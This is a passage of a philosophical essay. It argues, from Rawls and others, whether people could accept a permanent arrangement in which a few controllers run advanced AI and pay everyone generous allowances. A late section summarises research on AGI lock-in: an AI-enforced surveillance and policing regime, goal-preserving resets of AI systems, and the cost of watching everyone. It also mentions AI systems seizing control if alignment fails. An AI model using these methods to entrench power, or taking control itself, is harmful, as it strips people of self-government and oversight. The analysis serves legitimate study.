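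She does have to explain the controllers' own income. Suppose they keep 12 for each recipient, a tenth of what they pay out. If they could give up half of that without reducing what AI produces, everyone else's payments would rise from 120 to 126. That part of their income would then violate the difference principle, however comfortable the tenant is. The usual defence of high incomes is that they encourage people to train, work hard and take on responsibility. AI systems need no such encouragement, so only the controllers' own efforts could justify the extra money. If they threaten to run the systems badly unless they get it, they are using the kind of bargaining power that the original position removes.

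Philosophers also disagree about whether the difference principle favours the richer society at all. On one reading, it requires society to make the income of the worst off as high as possible in absolute terms. Freeman (2024) defends another reading in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, on which society must give the worst off the largest share possible at any given level of social wealth. Citizens may then decide democratically how much inequality and growth they want. For example, they could forgo some income to protect the environment or preserve a sense of community without doing the worst off an injustice. Freeman points out that Rawls did not require endless growth and described arrangements short of the maximum as just, though not the best.

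If Freeman is right, Society A's 40 may satisfy the difference principle as long as nobody there is better off at the expense of the poor. Society B's 120 may satisfy it too, but Society B is not preferable merely because 120 is higher. Freeman's reading also lets citizens make a decision that the people of Society B cannot. If the tenant and all his neighbours would rather have 100 and less construction, they cannot choose that.

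### A condition that Society B does not meet

Rawls concedes that a decent minimum prevents hostile strain, and the defender may want to use this concession because 120 is much more than a decent minimum. But Rawls was asking only how low the minimum could be without making the strains excessive in a society that has already adopted equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

Restricted utility also includes what Rawls calls the fair value of political liberty, a roughly equal chance for all citizens, rich or poor, to influence political decisions and hold office. Under any of the four tax systems, a woman with 50 who thinks she should have 60 can join a party, stand for office and try to change the rates. She may fail and grow cynical, but she has some power to change the system. The tenant has more than twice her income but none of these powers. Rawls's claim that she will not become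 hostile depends on her having them, so we can infer little from it about the tenant.

Waldron doesn't fill the gap either. He proposes his minimum as a limit within Rawls's second principle and leaves the first principle, with its political liberties, in place. His argument shows that severe need can make an agreement impossible to keep, but it doesn't show that people can keep every agreement that leaves nobody in need. The tenth person in the utilitarian example could have been rich and still unable to accept the ban on her religion.

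A defender might reply that the tenant's vote is nothing like her religion. That may be true, but it is a further claim that the defender would have to argue for without support from Rawls. The mismatch shows only that comparing 120 with the cost of a decent life cannot settle the matter.

On one prominent account, Society B does not provide even the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the things that people must be able to do or be to live a truly human life. The list includes health, friendship, play and control over one's environment, including political control. A society denies a group a minimally decent life if the group has no adequate way to exercise one of these capabilities. By this standard, raising the payments from 120 to 1,000 would not help. Such lists are controversial, and the defender could say that political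 control is good but not necessary, but she can't assume that the minimum is a sum of money.

### When people have nothing to contribute

Rawls's case for going beyond the minimum depends on reciprocity, which usually involves people doing things for one another. In a just society, he says, the least advantaged control fewer resources than others but do their full share, on terms that everyone recognises as mutually advantageous, so he refuses to describe them as objects of charity or pity. A hospital cleaner can say that the surgeon's high income depends partly on clean wards. In Society B, AI cleans the wards and perhaps performs the operations, so there is no work left for the tenant to do as his share.

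It is unclear whether the difference principle covers someone in his position. Freeman describes it as a standard for distribution among people who contribute their fair share to what society produces. But according to the Pomona notes, the principle makes no distinction between people who cannot find a market for their skills and people who do not try, so society would have to make the worst-off group as well off as possible even if everyone in it were unwilling to work. In support, the notes cite Rawls's remark that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a happy family and favourable circumstances.

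In section 53, Rawls takes a position between these two. He considers counting leisure as a primary good, so that someone who surfs all day receives his share as free time and has to support himself. But he adds that society must then make sure opportunities for fruitful work are generally available. Society B offers no such opportunities, so under this condition it can't hold the tenant's idleness against him. However, Rawls developed his idea of reciprocity for a society that needs its members' work.

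People who lose their work also lose the ability to withhold it. The hospital has to take into account that the cleaner can stop cleaning. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures with no such power. They lived among human beings but were so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would place no limits on us, and they would have no property except what we let them keep. He would not call our dealings with them society, because society presupposes a degree of equality.

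Annette Baier observes in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that these creatures are rational enough to obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status. But they have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties, because these grow out of the interests of people who are roughly equal. The tenant is in a similar position, since the controllers need nothing from him and, if machines do the policing, have no reason to fear his anger. An income of 120 is very gentle treatment, but on Hume's view the tenant would receive it out of kindness and could not demand it as a matter of justice.

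That would be an odd outcome for an agreement on principles of justice, because the parties are supposed to affirm its terms as just for the rest of their lives. Those terms would move nearly everyone into a condition where, according to Hume, justice no longer protects them.

Many people reject Hume's conclusion because they think a severely disabled child, for instance, has claims of justice whatever she can contribute. Allen Buchanan named the two sides in the title of a 1990 article, *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*. Justice as reciprocity bases people's claims on their contribution to a shared scheme, while subject-centered justice bases them on what people are like, for example that they have needs or can plan a life. In a 1991 article, Allan Gibbard placed Rawls between bargaining for advantage and impartial concern for everyone. He called Rawls's view justice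 as fair reciprocity, in which people are moved to make a fair return for what others do for them.

Subject-centred justice gives the tenant a claim that does not depend on work, but the size of that claim is uncertain. Waldron's minimum also rests on shared humanity, and it entitles the tenant to whatever a decent life costs in his society. If that is 60, his needs support his claim to half of his income, and his claim to the other half must rest on something else. Raising the payments would make him richer without strengthening his claim to the extra money.

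Fair reciprocity may offer more, because Hume's creatures are weak by nature, while the arrangement the parties are considering would make the tenant weak. Nobody in the original position is yet a controller or a dependant. A defender of the arrangement therefore can't tell the parties that most people deserve no share in control because they will have nothing to contribute, since the choice she recommends would be partly responsible for that.

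People can also do things for one another without working. Suppose that AI does all the work in Society A as well. Its citizens still share control of AI, and each accepts decisions that went against her because the others do the same when they lose. They also give one another information, criticism and restraint, which are valuable when a society has to make joint decisions. Reciprocity can therefore survive the end of work if people keep something that others need from them. In Society B, the tenant and his neighbours can still be good to each other, but they can give the controllers only obedience, which the controllers may not need.

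### A gift, a wage or an owner's share

Three people could each receive the same 120 on very different terms. One lives on an allowance from a rich uncle, another earns her money as a nurse, and the third owns shares in a profitable company.

| | Gift | Wage | Owner's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why the money comes | The giver chooses to give it | The recipient works for it | The recipient owns part of what produces it |
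| What the recipient can complain about | A broken promise, if the giver made one | Unfair terms for the work | Unfair treatment as an owner |
| What the recipient can do | Ask for more | Bargain, strike or leave | Vote, sell or go to court |

The guaranteed payments most resemble a promised gift. The promise entitles the tenant to complain if the money stops, but not to complain that 120 is the wrong amount, just as the nephew can't complain that his uncle promised him too little. Restricted utility bases its minimum on human need, and the difference principle bases one on what the better off have. If the controllers simply choose a figure, the tenant has no standard by which to judge it.

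Someone could answer that the controllers' generosity expresses respect because nobody can force them to be generous. Rawls makes a related point about the difference principle. The more advantaged hold most positions of authority and could easily take more than their share, so when they publicly affirm the principle, they clearly show the less advantaged that they accept reciprocity. The controllers would have even more power to take everything, and they would still pay 120. This answer is reasonable if they also affirm a principle that explains the payments, such as "we will keep nothing that we could give you without making you poorer later", but much less persuasive if they affirm only the amount.

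The payments could also be a wage for keeping quiet, in which case the tenant does contribute something by not making trouble. But Rawls distinguishes what society owes people from what a prudent government pays to prevent unrest. Such a wage depends on how much trouble the recipient could cause, so if he has as little power as Hume's creatures, a fair wage would be close to zero.

Ownership is more promising. A retired teacher who lives on dividends does nothing for the company, and nobody thinks she is receiving charity. If the tenant owned a share of the AI systems that produce his 120, he could receive the same amount every month and think of it as his own. He might have good grounds for claiming a share. Developers trained their AI models on what millions of people had written, and they rely on science, schools and roads that earlier generations paid for. A payment on those grounds would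 be a return on a contribution, even if he never worked.

Ownership is central to Rawls's account of just institutions. Welfare-state capitalism lets a small class own nearly all the means of production and tops up low incomes afterwards. Rawls prefers a property-owning democracy, which spreads productive property, education and skills widely from the start, partly to prevent a few people from controlling the economy and, through it, politics. He would also accept socialism with democratic government and competitive markets. He grants that welfare payments can be quite generous, but thinks welfare-state capitalism lacks a principle of reciprocity and may produce a discouraged underclass that depends on the payments and takes no part in public life.

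Society B looks like welfare-state capitalism taken to an extreme, with fewer owners and much larger payments. Rawls's prediction may not apply to it, because the underclass he describes lives below a working majority and can compare itself with people who have jobs. When nearly everyone lives on the payments, doing so carries less shame. Many retired people are cheerful and busy, and they don't see their pensions as proof of failure. But they earned those pensions, and in a democracy they can still vote on them.

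The controllers could try to meet the objection by giving each person a share certificate along with the 120. Freeman notes that Rawls counts personal property, such as a home and belongings, among the basic liberties, but not the ownership of productive assets. The tenant therefore cannot demand a share in AI as a basic liberty, as he can demand to keep his flat. Rawls also does not insist on a dividend that gives everyone an equal part of the social product, so the certificate's value would have to come from what it lets the tenant do.

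If the shares carry votes over how the controllers use AI, and the votes can change the outcome, the tenant has a say and control is no longer concentrated. If they carry no votes, their value depends on other protections. Ordinary investors who hold non-voting shares can usually sell them, inspect the company's accounts, and, if the directors cheat them, sue in courts that the directors do not run. In Society B, no court can overrule the controllers on anything about AI, including how much it earns and how much of that they pay out, so the tenant would own his shares in name but receive whatever the controllers decided to give him.

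## Could people accept having no political say?

Even if the controllers always pay, so the tenant never has to worry about money, he still has no say in how they use AI. The defender of Society B thinks the tenant can live with that. She grants that he could not accept a ban on his religion, but she thinks a vote is a much smaller thing to lose.

### Why Rawls counts a say as basic

In the original position, each person has one representative, and all representatives count equally. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised edition) extends this equality to politics. Rawls argues that because a state has final authority over its territory, enforces its decisions and permanently affects what people can expect from life, its constitution should, as far as practicable, give all citizens an equal right to take part in making the laws they must obey. He calls this the principle of participation.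 Control of advanced AI fits his description of the state about as well as government does, because in an economy that runs on AI, whoever decides what the systems produce, and for whom, also decides what everyone else can expect from life.

In *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, the philosopher David Estlund rejects the comparison between the original position and a legislature. Each party in the original position looks after one person's interests, and whatever the parties agree to under fair conditions counts as just. Voters and legislators have to aim at laws that are just by an existing standard, and they might do this better if some people had more influence than others. If Estlund is right, equality among the parties doesn't show that citizens need equal votes, and the case for giving people a political say needs other support.

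Some of that support comes from the idea of fair value. Marx and others objected that equal political rights are merely formal when the rich control political life. Rawls answers in *Justice as Fairness* by guaranteeing the fair value of the political liberties, and only of those. He wants society to ensure that poorer citizens can influence elections, but he thinks it would be divisive to fund people's pilgrimages according to how much their faith demands. One reason for treating the political liberties differently is that politics has limited space. A donor who buys up the airtime keeps others from being heard, while a family that goes on a pilgrimage leaves other families as free to pray as before. Without the guarantee, people with greater means could combine to exclude those with less, and the difference principle would presumably not stop them.

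In Society B the controllers hold all political power. Suppose they let everyone else elect a parliament with power over everything except AI. Even with perfectly fair elections, the parliament would have little left to decide if AI grew the food, taught the children and guarded the streets. The tenant's vote would then be formal in Marx's sense.

Rawls says that constitutional governments have historically failed to secure fair value and never seem to have seriously considered how to do so. He expects less favoured citizens who lack the means to exercise their fair share of influence to "withdraw into apathy and resentment". But if nobody could accept a system without fair value, nobody could accept most real democracies. Unlike the tenant in Society B, though, a citizen of a flawed democracy has been promised equal rights. She can appeal to that promise when she campaigns for limits on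 donations, and she sometimes wins.

### Who owns the machines

Limits on donations may not be enough. Edmundson, in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, argues that a society cannot guarantee fair value unless the public owns the main means of production. These are what Lenin's government in the 1920s called the commanding heights of the economy, so small businesses could stay private. Rawls had left open the choice between a property-owning democracy and democratic socialism, but Edmundson thinks the guarantee of fair value settles it in favour of socialism. He argues that concentrated wealth tends to turn into political domination, and that prudent people writing a constitution would not risk leaving the matter to later legislation.

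If any industry is important enough to be publicly owned, it is one whose machines do nearly all the work. By this standard, the Sanders bill falls short because it would give the public only half of the largest American AI companies.

Public ownership does not guarantee a say, though, because the controllers could be officials who run the systems in the people's name. Edmundson does not equate public ownership with central state control. He cites the economist John Roemer's proposal, in which firms still seek profits but everyone receives their net earnings as a social dividend. Rawls also warns that legislators under socialism need to be independent of bureaucratic power, just as legislators elsewhere need to be independent of private wealth. The most important question for the tenant is whether he and his neighbours can remove whoever runs the machines. Democracies have regulated railways,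 banks and power companies without owning them, with mixed results, so public ownership may not be the only way to secure that power.

### What one vote is worth

Each person's loss in Society B can look tiny, however society arranges ownership. Suppose 100 million other people are voting on a question about AI in Society A, and a woman thinks the number in favour is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 million and 55 million. Her vote decides the result only if the others split exactly evenly, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. If winning would be worth 40 to her, as much as her whole income, her vote is worth 0.000004. Society B offers her 80 more, so she should give up her vote in exchange unless she values voting for its own sake.

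This calculation gives the value of one vote when a hundred million other people keep theirs. But the parties choose for everyone at once. If they accept Society B, everyone loses the vote, and the public loses its power to remove its rulers, which no single voter ever had. Most of what the tenant loses is the protection that other people's votes gave him. Similarly, a child who misses a measles vaccination is in little danger if all the other children have had one, but in much more danger if none of them has.

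Even someone with no interest in politics loses this protection, along with the option to take part. Edmundson explains that part of fair value is that people who opt out of politics would have roughly equal influence if they opted in.

Still, protection requires only that someone outside the ruling group has power, and that person need not be the tenant. If a lottery picked a million people every few years to vote on AI for everyone else, the rulers would have to worry about losing office, and the tenant would be about as safe as if he had a vote himself. If the same million families always held the votes, he might be nearly as safe, but he could reasonably ask why it was always them. A say therefore gives people equal standing as well as protection, and Society B provides neither.

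### Giving up a say for something else

In *Justice as Fairness*, as Estlund notes, Rawls agrees with liberals who give the political liberties less intrinsic value than freedom of thought and conscience. He also reports the classical liberal view that if people had to choose between the political liberties and all the others, a good sovereign who respected the others and upheld the rule of law would be far preferable. Society B's controllers look rather like that sovereign, since they don't interfere with freedom of conscience.

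Rawls allows unequal political liberty if the people who have less of it could accept it in return for greater protection of their other liberties. His example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to better-educated people. They would have enough votes to block laws that served the class interest of the uneducated, but not enough to pass laws that served their own. Such a scheme could be perfectly just if wiser voting made everyone's freedoms safer. Estlund argues that Rawls meant this seriously and that it follows from the rest of Rawls's theory. On his reading, a society could justify unequal votes even when it wasn't facing disaster.

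Society B fails even this permissive test. The people of Society A already have freedom of religion, speech and movement, so the tenant who gives up his vote gains 80 in income but no further liberty. The defender may ask why a party that would give up some political power for safer worship should refuse to give it up for three times the income. Answering that liberty has priority would again be circular.

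A better answer is that the party does not know whom it represents. Rawls expects only a small fraction of people in a well-governed state to devote much time to politics, but to come more or less equally from every part of society. Some of the people who live on the payments would have organised a union or spent their lives trying to change the schools. They can publish whatever they like in Society B, but nobody who makes the decisions will ever need their agreement. The strains of commitment concern whoever is in the worst position, so it does not help these people that most of their neighbours are indifferent.

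This argument does not extend to a man who longs to be king, even though he would find democracy hard to accept, because he wants a position that he could not share with everyone else. Rawls says that political liberty gives each person an equal voice in settling basic social conditions and requires her to moderate her claims by what others can recognise as just. He says it is not meant to satisfy a quest for power. The frustrated organiser asks only for what everyone else could have too. The argument is still weaker than the one about religion, because it is unclear how many people would find exclusion unbearable rather than merely annoying.

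### The ship's captain

Rawls says that passengers on a ship let the captain steer because they believe he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that a state is like a ship, Rawls says, the political liberties are subordinate to the other freedoms. A defender of Society B could say that AI has made the analogy much stronger, because the controllers' systems might understand the economy or the climate better than any voter does.

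Passengers can benefit from a captain's skill only by having him as captain, but here the knowledge would be in the AI systems, which could advise an elected assembly equally well. The controllers might be good at managing AI, but that would justify hiring them as employees who could be dismissed, not giving them permanent control.

The second reason is also doubtful. A captain usually shares his passengers' danger, whereas the controllers could prosper under policies that made everyone else's lives worse. Even if they kept paying 120, they could let AI tutors teach every child a view of history that flattered them, or build over the places people love. The passengers also chose their destination before boarding, but people disagree about what AI should be for, and skill at controlling it does not settle that. Rawls treats disagreement as normal in politics, even among honest people who want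 to follow much the same principles.

Estlund takes seriously the possibility that some people might still have better political judgement than others, but he acknowledges that people might reasonably object to any proposed test of it. They might object to using education as the test, for example, because it has historically been correlated with race and class. The controllers of Society B have not passed any test and are in charge because they gained control first.

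### Whether exclusion is an insult

Rawls also thinks that political liberty benefits the people who have it, apart from producing good laws. Drawing on Mill, he says that equal political rights, when they have their fair value, increase the average citizen's self-esteem and sense of political competence. Other people expect her to vote and therefore to have opinions, and she has to defend those opinions to people whose interests differ from hers. Without this experience, people can become isolated in their small circles and see other citizens as rivals or obstacles, which is close to how Rawls describes withdrawal.

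Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Steven Wall, in a 2006 article, doubted that Rawls had shown why the political liberties deserve special treatment. In a passage that Estlund quotes, Wall points out that self-respect can count against special treatment as well as for it. Having fewer votes than others might damage my self-respect, but so might a voting system that leaves my freedom of conscience less safe than it could be. Meena Krishnamurthy (2013) argues instead that people need equal political liberties, with their fair value, to support their self-respect. Wall's point does not weaken her argument in Society B, because taking away the vote there does not make anyone's freedom of conscience safer.

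Estlund adds a condition that both sides have to meet, which is that a blow to self-respect counts only if people can reasonably see the arrangement as denying their status as equals. He suggests that many Americans may feel their self-respect threatened as the non-white share of the population grows, but this does not show any injustice. He thinks extra votes for good judgement need not deny anyone's equal status, because they don't imply that anyone's interests matter less.

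The tenant has a stronger complaint than one of Mill's less educated voters. Mill would have left that voter with a vote, and he or his children could get an education. The tenant has no vote and cannot earn one. If the defender says that small groups make decisions faster, the tenant can ask why it has to be this small group. The controllers could answer part of his complaint by choosing their successors through an open examination, though he still could not dismiss them.

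But Society B doesn't single him out. Having no vote, like living on the payments, is less shameful when almost everyone is in the same position, and he may rarely think about it. Estlund's standard, though, depends on how he could reasonably understand the arrangement when he does think about it, and the most natural reading is that a thousand people count as fit to govern and he does not.

### Power used for good ends

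In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that good results cannot fully answer the objections to power that some people exercise over others through automated computer systems. People with this power determine what others may know, what they may have and which options are open to them. Even when they use it for noble ends, it raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Good results might outweigh these objections, but to resolve them, the right people must also exercise the power in the right way.

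Lazar gives the example of the phone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. To work well on most phones, the apps had to use a system that Google and Apple had built. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, even if the companies struck the right balance.

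Society B meets Lazar's first standard because, by assumption, the controllers use their power well. It could meet part of the second if they published their rules, treated like cases alike, explained their decisions and heard appeals. But Lazar also wants people to be able to review the conduct of those in power and perhaps dismiss them, and nobody can review or dismiss the controllers. The controllers fail the third standard completely. Lazar argues that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people, and it is hard to think of an institution more pervasive than the AI in Society B.

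His distinction between outweighing an objection and resolving it applies here. The tenant might say, "I ought to have a vote, but for 120 I will put up with it." The tenant would then regard the arrangement as a good deal that wrongs him, whereas Rawls requires him to affirm it as just.

Many people used the contact-tracing apps without minding who had designed them, so power without authority does not always cause strain. But the companies' decision covered a narrow part of life. Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how few people hold it. The controllers' power is extreme in all three respects.

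### Human rights and consultation

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) describes "benevolent absolutisms", societies that honour human rights but are not well-ordered because they deny their members a meaningful role in political decisions. Society B fits this description almost exactly, and the payments do not change that.

He contrasts them with decent societies, which are not liberal but do give citizens a substantial role in decisions, such as through associations and groups. His imaginary example is Kazanistan, a Muslim society with what he calls a decent consultation hierarchy. Rawls counts decent societies as well-ordered and thinks liberal ones should accept them as members in good standing of an international society. This is a standard for dealing with foreign countries, so it does not mean that the parties could choose Kazanistan's institutions for themselves. Still, it shows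 that he saw an important difference between having some role in decisions and having none.

People might still be able to affirm principles even if they have no role in political decisions. Someone who joins a church, for example, can sincerely accept teachings she had no part in writing. But she can leave if she stops believing them, while the tenant has no comparable way out of Society B.

Suppose every district elects delegates to a world assembly, and the controllers explain their plans to it, listen to objections and reply in writing before they decide. Being heard may make an unwelcome decision easier to accept, and the controllers might avoid some mistakes. But Rawls says a constitutional democracy needs a legislature that makes law. He says a forum where the executive explains its actions and finds out what the public feels is not enough, and the assembly is very like that. He also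 says that occasional referendums, held when they suit the people in office, are no substitute for regular elections.

Whether the new assembly gives people a substantial role depends on what happens when it objects. Suppose the controllers want to build a data centre that would use most of a valley's water, and nine in ten delegates oppose it. If the controllers build it anyway, the valley's people have only been heard. If a rule requires the controllers to stop, and someone else can enforce it, people outside the group do have a say. The case is harder to judge if the controllers always give way although nothing obliges them to. The valley's people keep their water and may be quite content with how things are run, but they have the water, like their 120, only because the controllers choose to let them have it.

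## What difference does it make that the arrangement is permanent?

The two societies make different things permanent. In Society A, citizens and their descendants have to honour Rawls's principles for life, whereas Society B permanently leaves control of advanced AI to a few. So although a defender of Society B may object that permanence cannot count against it because Rawls's own principles are permanent too, the objection overlooks this difference.

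### Final principles and fixed positions

In Society A the principles are final, but the people in office change. Rawls wants a constitution that guarantees the equal basic liberties "once and for all", because people with deeply opposed religious and moral convictions need a secure basis for trusting one another. Such a constitution permanently denies everyone the power to exclude others. It doesn't settle who governs, what they do with AI or how long they stay, so people who have little power now can still gain it later. In Society B, the agreement itself permanently gives control of advanced AI to a few.

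People often tolerate a government they dislike because they expect to see the end of it. If the controllers had to hold elections after thirty years, a tenant who was 40 when they took over could expect to vote at 70, and his ten-year-old daughter could expect to vote at 40. If the arrangement were permanent, he could expect neither, and he would lose that reason to tolerate it.

Citizens of a badly run country can sometimes emigrate, and a government that needs workers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them. The tenant is also free to travel, but if the controllers' power covers the world, he will live under them wherever he goes. They don't need his work either, so they would lose nothing if he left.

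Many people at the bottom of a society take comfort in thinking that their children will do better. Under a permanent arrangement, the tenant's daughter will inherit his comfortable income and his exclusion from control of AI, even if she understands AI better than any of the controllers.

Permanence prevents fights over the succession and lets people make long plans without worrying that an election will upset them. But people need only stable laws and payments to plan ahead, and they can have those without permanent rulers. Many countries change governments every few years and still pay pensions on time.

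The tenant might also doubt that Society B will last, since most regimes eventually fall. This doubt could make his life easier to bear, but it would not help him agree in good faith. If he promises to uphold the arrangement forever while privately counting on its collapse, he is like the gambler who means to back out if he loses. The test therefore applies even if permanent control turns out to be impossible. If permanent control is possible, the tenant's situation is much worse, because his private hope is also false.

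### How AI could make control last

History gives him some grounds for hope that the arrangement will end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of such failures. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The usual causes were that foreign armies invaded, leaders died and their successors had other ideas, inventions such as the printing press spread new beliefs, and rulers had to rely on people whose aims differed from their own.

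The controllers could deal with these problems in four steps.

1. They record what they want. A written constitution leaves gaps for later readers to argue over, so they store entire AI minds that can judge new cases as the founders would have. Digital error correction keeps the copies exact, and copies in many places survive local disasters.
2. They give all the work that their power depends on, including policing, soldiering and administration, to AI systems that share their goals.
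3. They stop those goals from shifting as the systems learn. They can reset a system to an earlier version, have other systems supervise it, or put a hard question to many copies and follow the majority.
4. They prevent anyone else from gaining enough power to threaten them, mainly by watching for dangerous weapons and rival organisations.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a similar scheme in which the rulers reload the original AI from time to time to check its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court. He also suggests that rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values exactly. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.

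Watching everybody with AI may be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person full-time would cost almost $88,000 a year. They also report that the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching one person would cost less than $900 a year. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

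The report claims that such a regime is feasible but says little about how likely it is. The second step depends on solving the alignment problem, that of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and the report acknowledges that nobody has solved it. It argues that the controllers would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant group could ban competing systems and take its time. It also concedes that it cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift, and that hacking might be especially dangerous in a very centralised world. These doubts are serious, but they offer the tenant little comfort, because the report predicts that if alignment fails, AI systems rather than the public will end up in charge.

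Longer lives might matter less than one would expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that other people usually remove dictators before old age does, so obedient machines would protect the controllers better than life-extending medicine would.

MacAskill adds that the controllers don't need a perfect system at the start. They might first secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. If it stays at 10%, their chance of keeping power through twenty periods is about 12%. Halving the risk while doubling the length of the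 period would be difficult, and MacAskill describes how it could happen without estimating how likely it is. He says he isn't confident that any of this will happen, and that a dictator might later choose to give up power, though the tenant would have no say in that choice.

### Selling oneself and one's children

Philosophers have long asked whether people can give up their freedom permanently. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a whole people could submit to a king, just as an individual could sell himself into slavery. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people give up their liberty only for their own advantage, and he could not see what advantage a king offered them. A king might bring peace and quiet, he granted, but "tranquillity is found also in dungeons". He thought that anyone who gave himself away for nothing would be out of his mind, and that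 the same was true of a whole people.

This part of the argument does not apply well to Society B. Rousseau's kings lived off their subjects, but the controllers support the tenant and pay him three times what he would have in Society A, so a person could accept those terms without being mad.

Rousseau's argument about children is harder to answer. He says that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. While they are young, a father may set terms in their name for their safety and welfare, but may not hand them over irrevocably. Rousseau concludes that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary.

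If the tenant accepts Society B on his daughter's behalf, she can never undo his choice, even as an adult. Parents make other major decisions for their children, but some of these can be reversed later. A couple who emigrate choose their child's country, language and probably friends. The child may resent it, but can move back after growing up.

Society B takes power away from the daughter, whereas Society A takes away only her chance to disenfranchise other people. A defender might reply that Society A also binds people who never agreed to it, but so do real constitutions. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. That rule prevents today's voters from taking power away from tomorrow's.

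The defender can also say that Rawls already dealt with the problem of children. His parties do not know which generation they belong to, so none of them is an ancestor signing away the rights of descendants. Each chooses for a person who might be born at any time. This answers Rousseau's complaint that parents lack the authority to make such a choice, but it creates a difficulty for Society B. The person a party represents might be born three hundred years after the controllers took over. The controllers may have had a good reason to take over, such as a dangerous race between rival developers. If that race ended centuries ago, she would have to affirm their control as just even though the reason for it had disappeared.

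In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, even though the seller gives up only his own freedom. We normally let people make their own bargains out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of that liberty. Mill added that when people freely stay in a situation, we can presume they find it at least bearable, but we cannot presume this about a slave, because he has no choice about staying.

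The same is true of the tenant. If a woman stays in a job for ten years when she could get another, that is some evidence that the job suits her. The tenant's ten years in Society B are not evidence that it suits him, because he would still be there if he hated it.

The tenant in Society B is not a slave, however. A slave's owner can decide where he lives and what he does all day, and can sell him or separate him from his wife. The tenant decides these things for himself, and he is well off. Mill also recognises that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, so his argument does not show that every permanent limit is void. The tenant resembles a slave only in that he cannot end the arrangement and has no protection if those in charge start to treat him worse. The controllers have promised not to, and the defender's case depends on how reliable that promise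 is.

### What a guarantee is worth

When a bank guarantees a loan, the lender can go to court if the bank refuses to pay, but the tenant has no court that could make the controllers pay. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) calls this a commitment problem.

The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will make whatever deal produces the most, no matter who owns what. By analogy, it might not matter much who rules a country, because rulers and citizens would agree on the policies that produce the most and then divide the gains. Acemoglu objects that such a deal needs an enforceable contract. Because the state enforces contracts, nobody can enforce one against whoever controls the state.

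Citizens can't bind themselves either. If rulers agree to step down in return for a pension, the citizens could refuse to pay it once the rulers have lost their power. Controllers who are tired of governing might therefore stay because they don't trust the public to treat them well afterwards.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, reports a laboratory experiment in which outcomes improved when participants had more ways to commit themselves. This supports the theory, although people in a laboratory have much less to gain by breaking their word than the controllers would.

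Rulers sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, and Acemoglu's model helps explain why. Each year the citizens decide how much to produce, and then the ruler decides how much to take. If he takes everything, they stop producing anything he can tax, leaving him only the income from natural resources, which he receives whatever they do.

Suppose the citizens produce 100 a year on top of the income from resources, and the ruler has promised to take only 30 of that 100. Suppose he also values income next year at 90% of the same income this year. Keeping his promise is then worth 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 to him, while breaking it gives him 100 once and nothing later. So he has a selfish reason to keep his promise, and that reason would be stronger if he were more patient.

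In Society B, all income is like the income from natural resources, because the AI systems produce it whether or not the tenant cooperates. In the earlier example, the controllers kept 12 for each recipient and paid out 120, so the systems produced 132 per recipient. With the same discounting, continuing to pay is worth 12 / 0.1 = 120 to the controllers and stopping is worth 132 / 0.1 = 1,320. This comparison doesn't depend on how patient the controllers are, because stopping gives them eleven times as much every year.

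Acemoglu's rulers care only about income, but real people also care about their reputations, their consciences and sometimes other people. The controllers would also have little use for more money. If there were a thousand of them and eight billion recipients, keeping 12 per recipient would give each controller 96 million, or 800,000 times the tenant's income. It is hard to imagine anyone cutting off the payments to live even more luxuriously.

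A grand project is a more likely reason. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some goals do not become less pressing as resources grow. Someone who wants to settle as much of space as possible can always use more energy and machines, and might come to see allowances for eight billion people as a waste.

Rawls expects trouble from the more advantaged even in a just society. He says their authority and political power leave them "more strongly tempted to violate any principle of justice". He even wonders whether the inequalities his own difference principle permits might be too great for stability.

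In Rawls's society, the better off have reasons to resist the temptation. They have grown up seeing themselves as equal citizens cooperating with the others, they know luck and shared institutions have already favoured them, and they benefit from the trust that develops when nobody exploits a stronger bargaining position. The controllers might also recognise their luck, but they are not the tenant's political equals and can manage without his trust.

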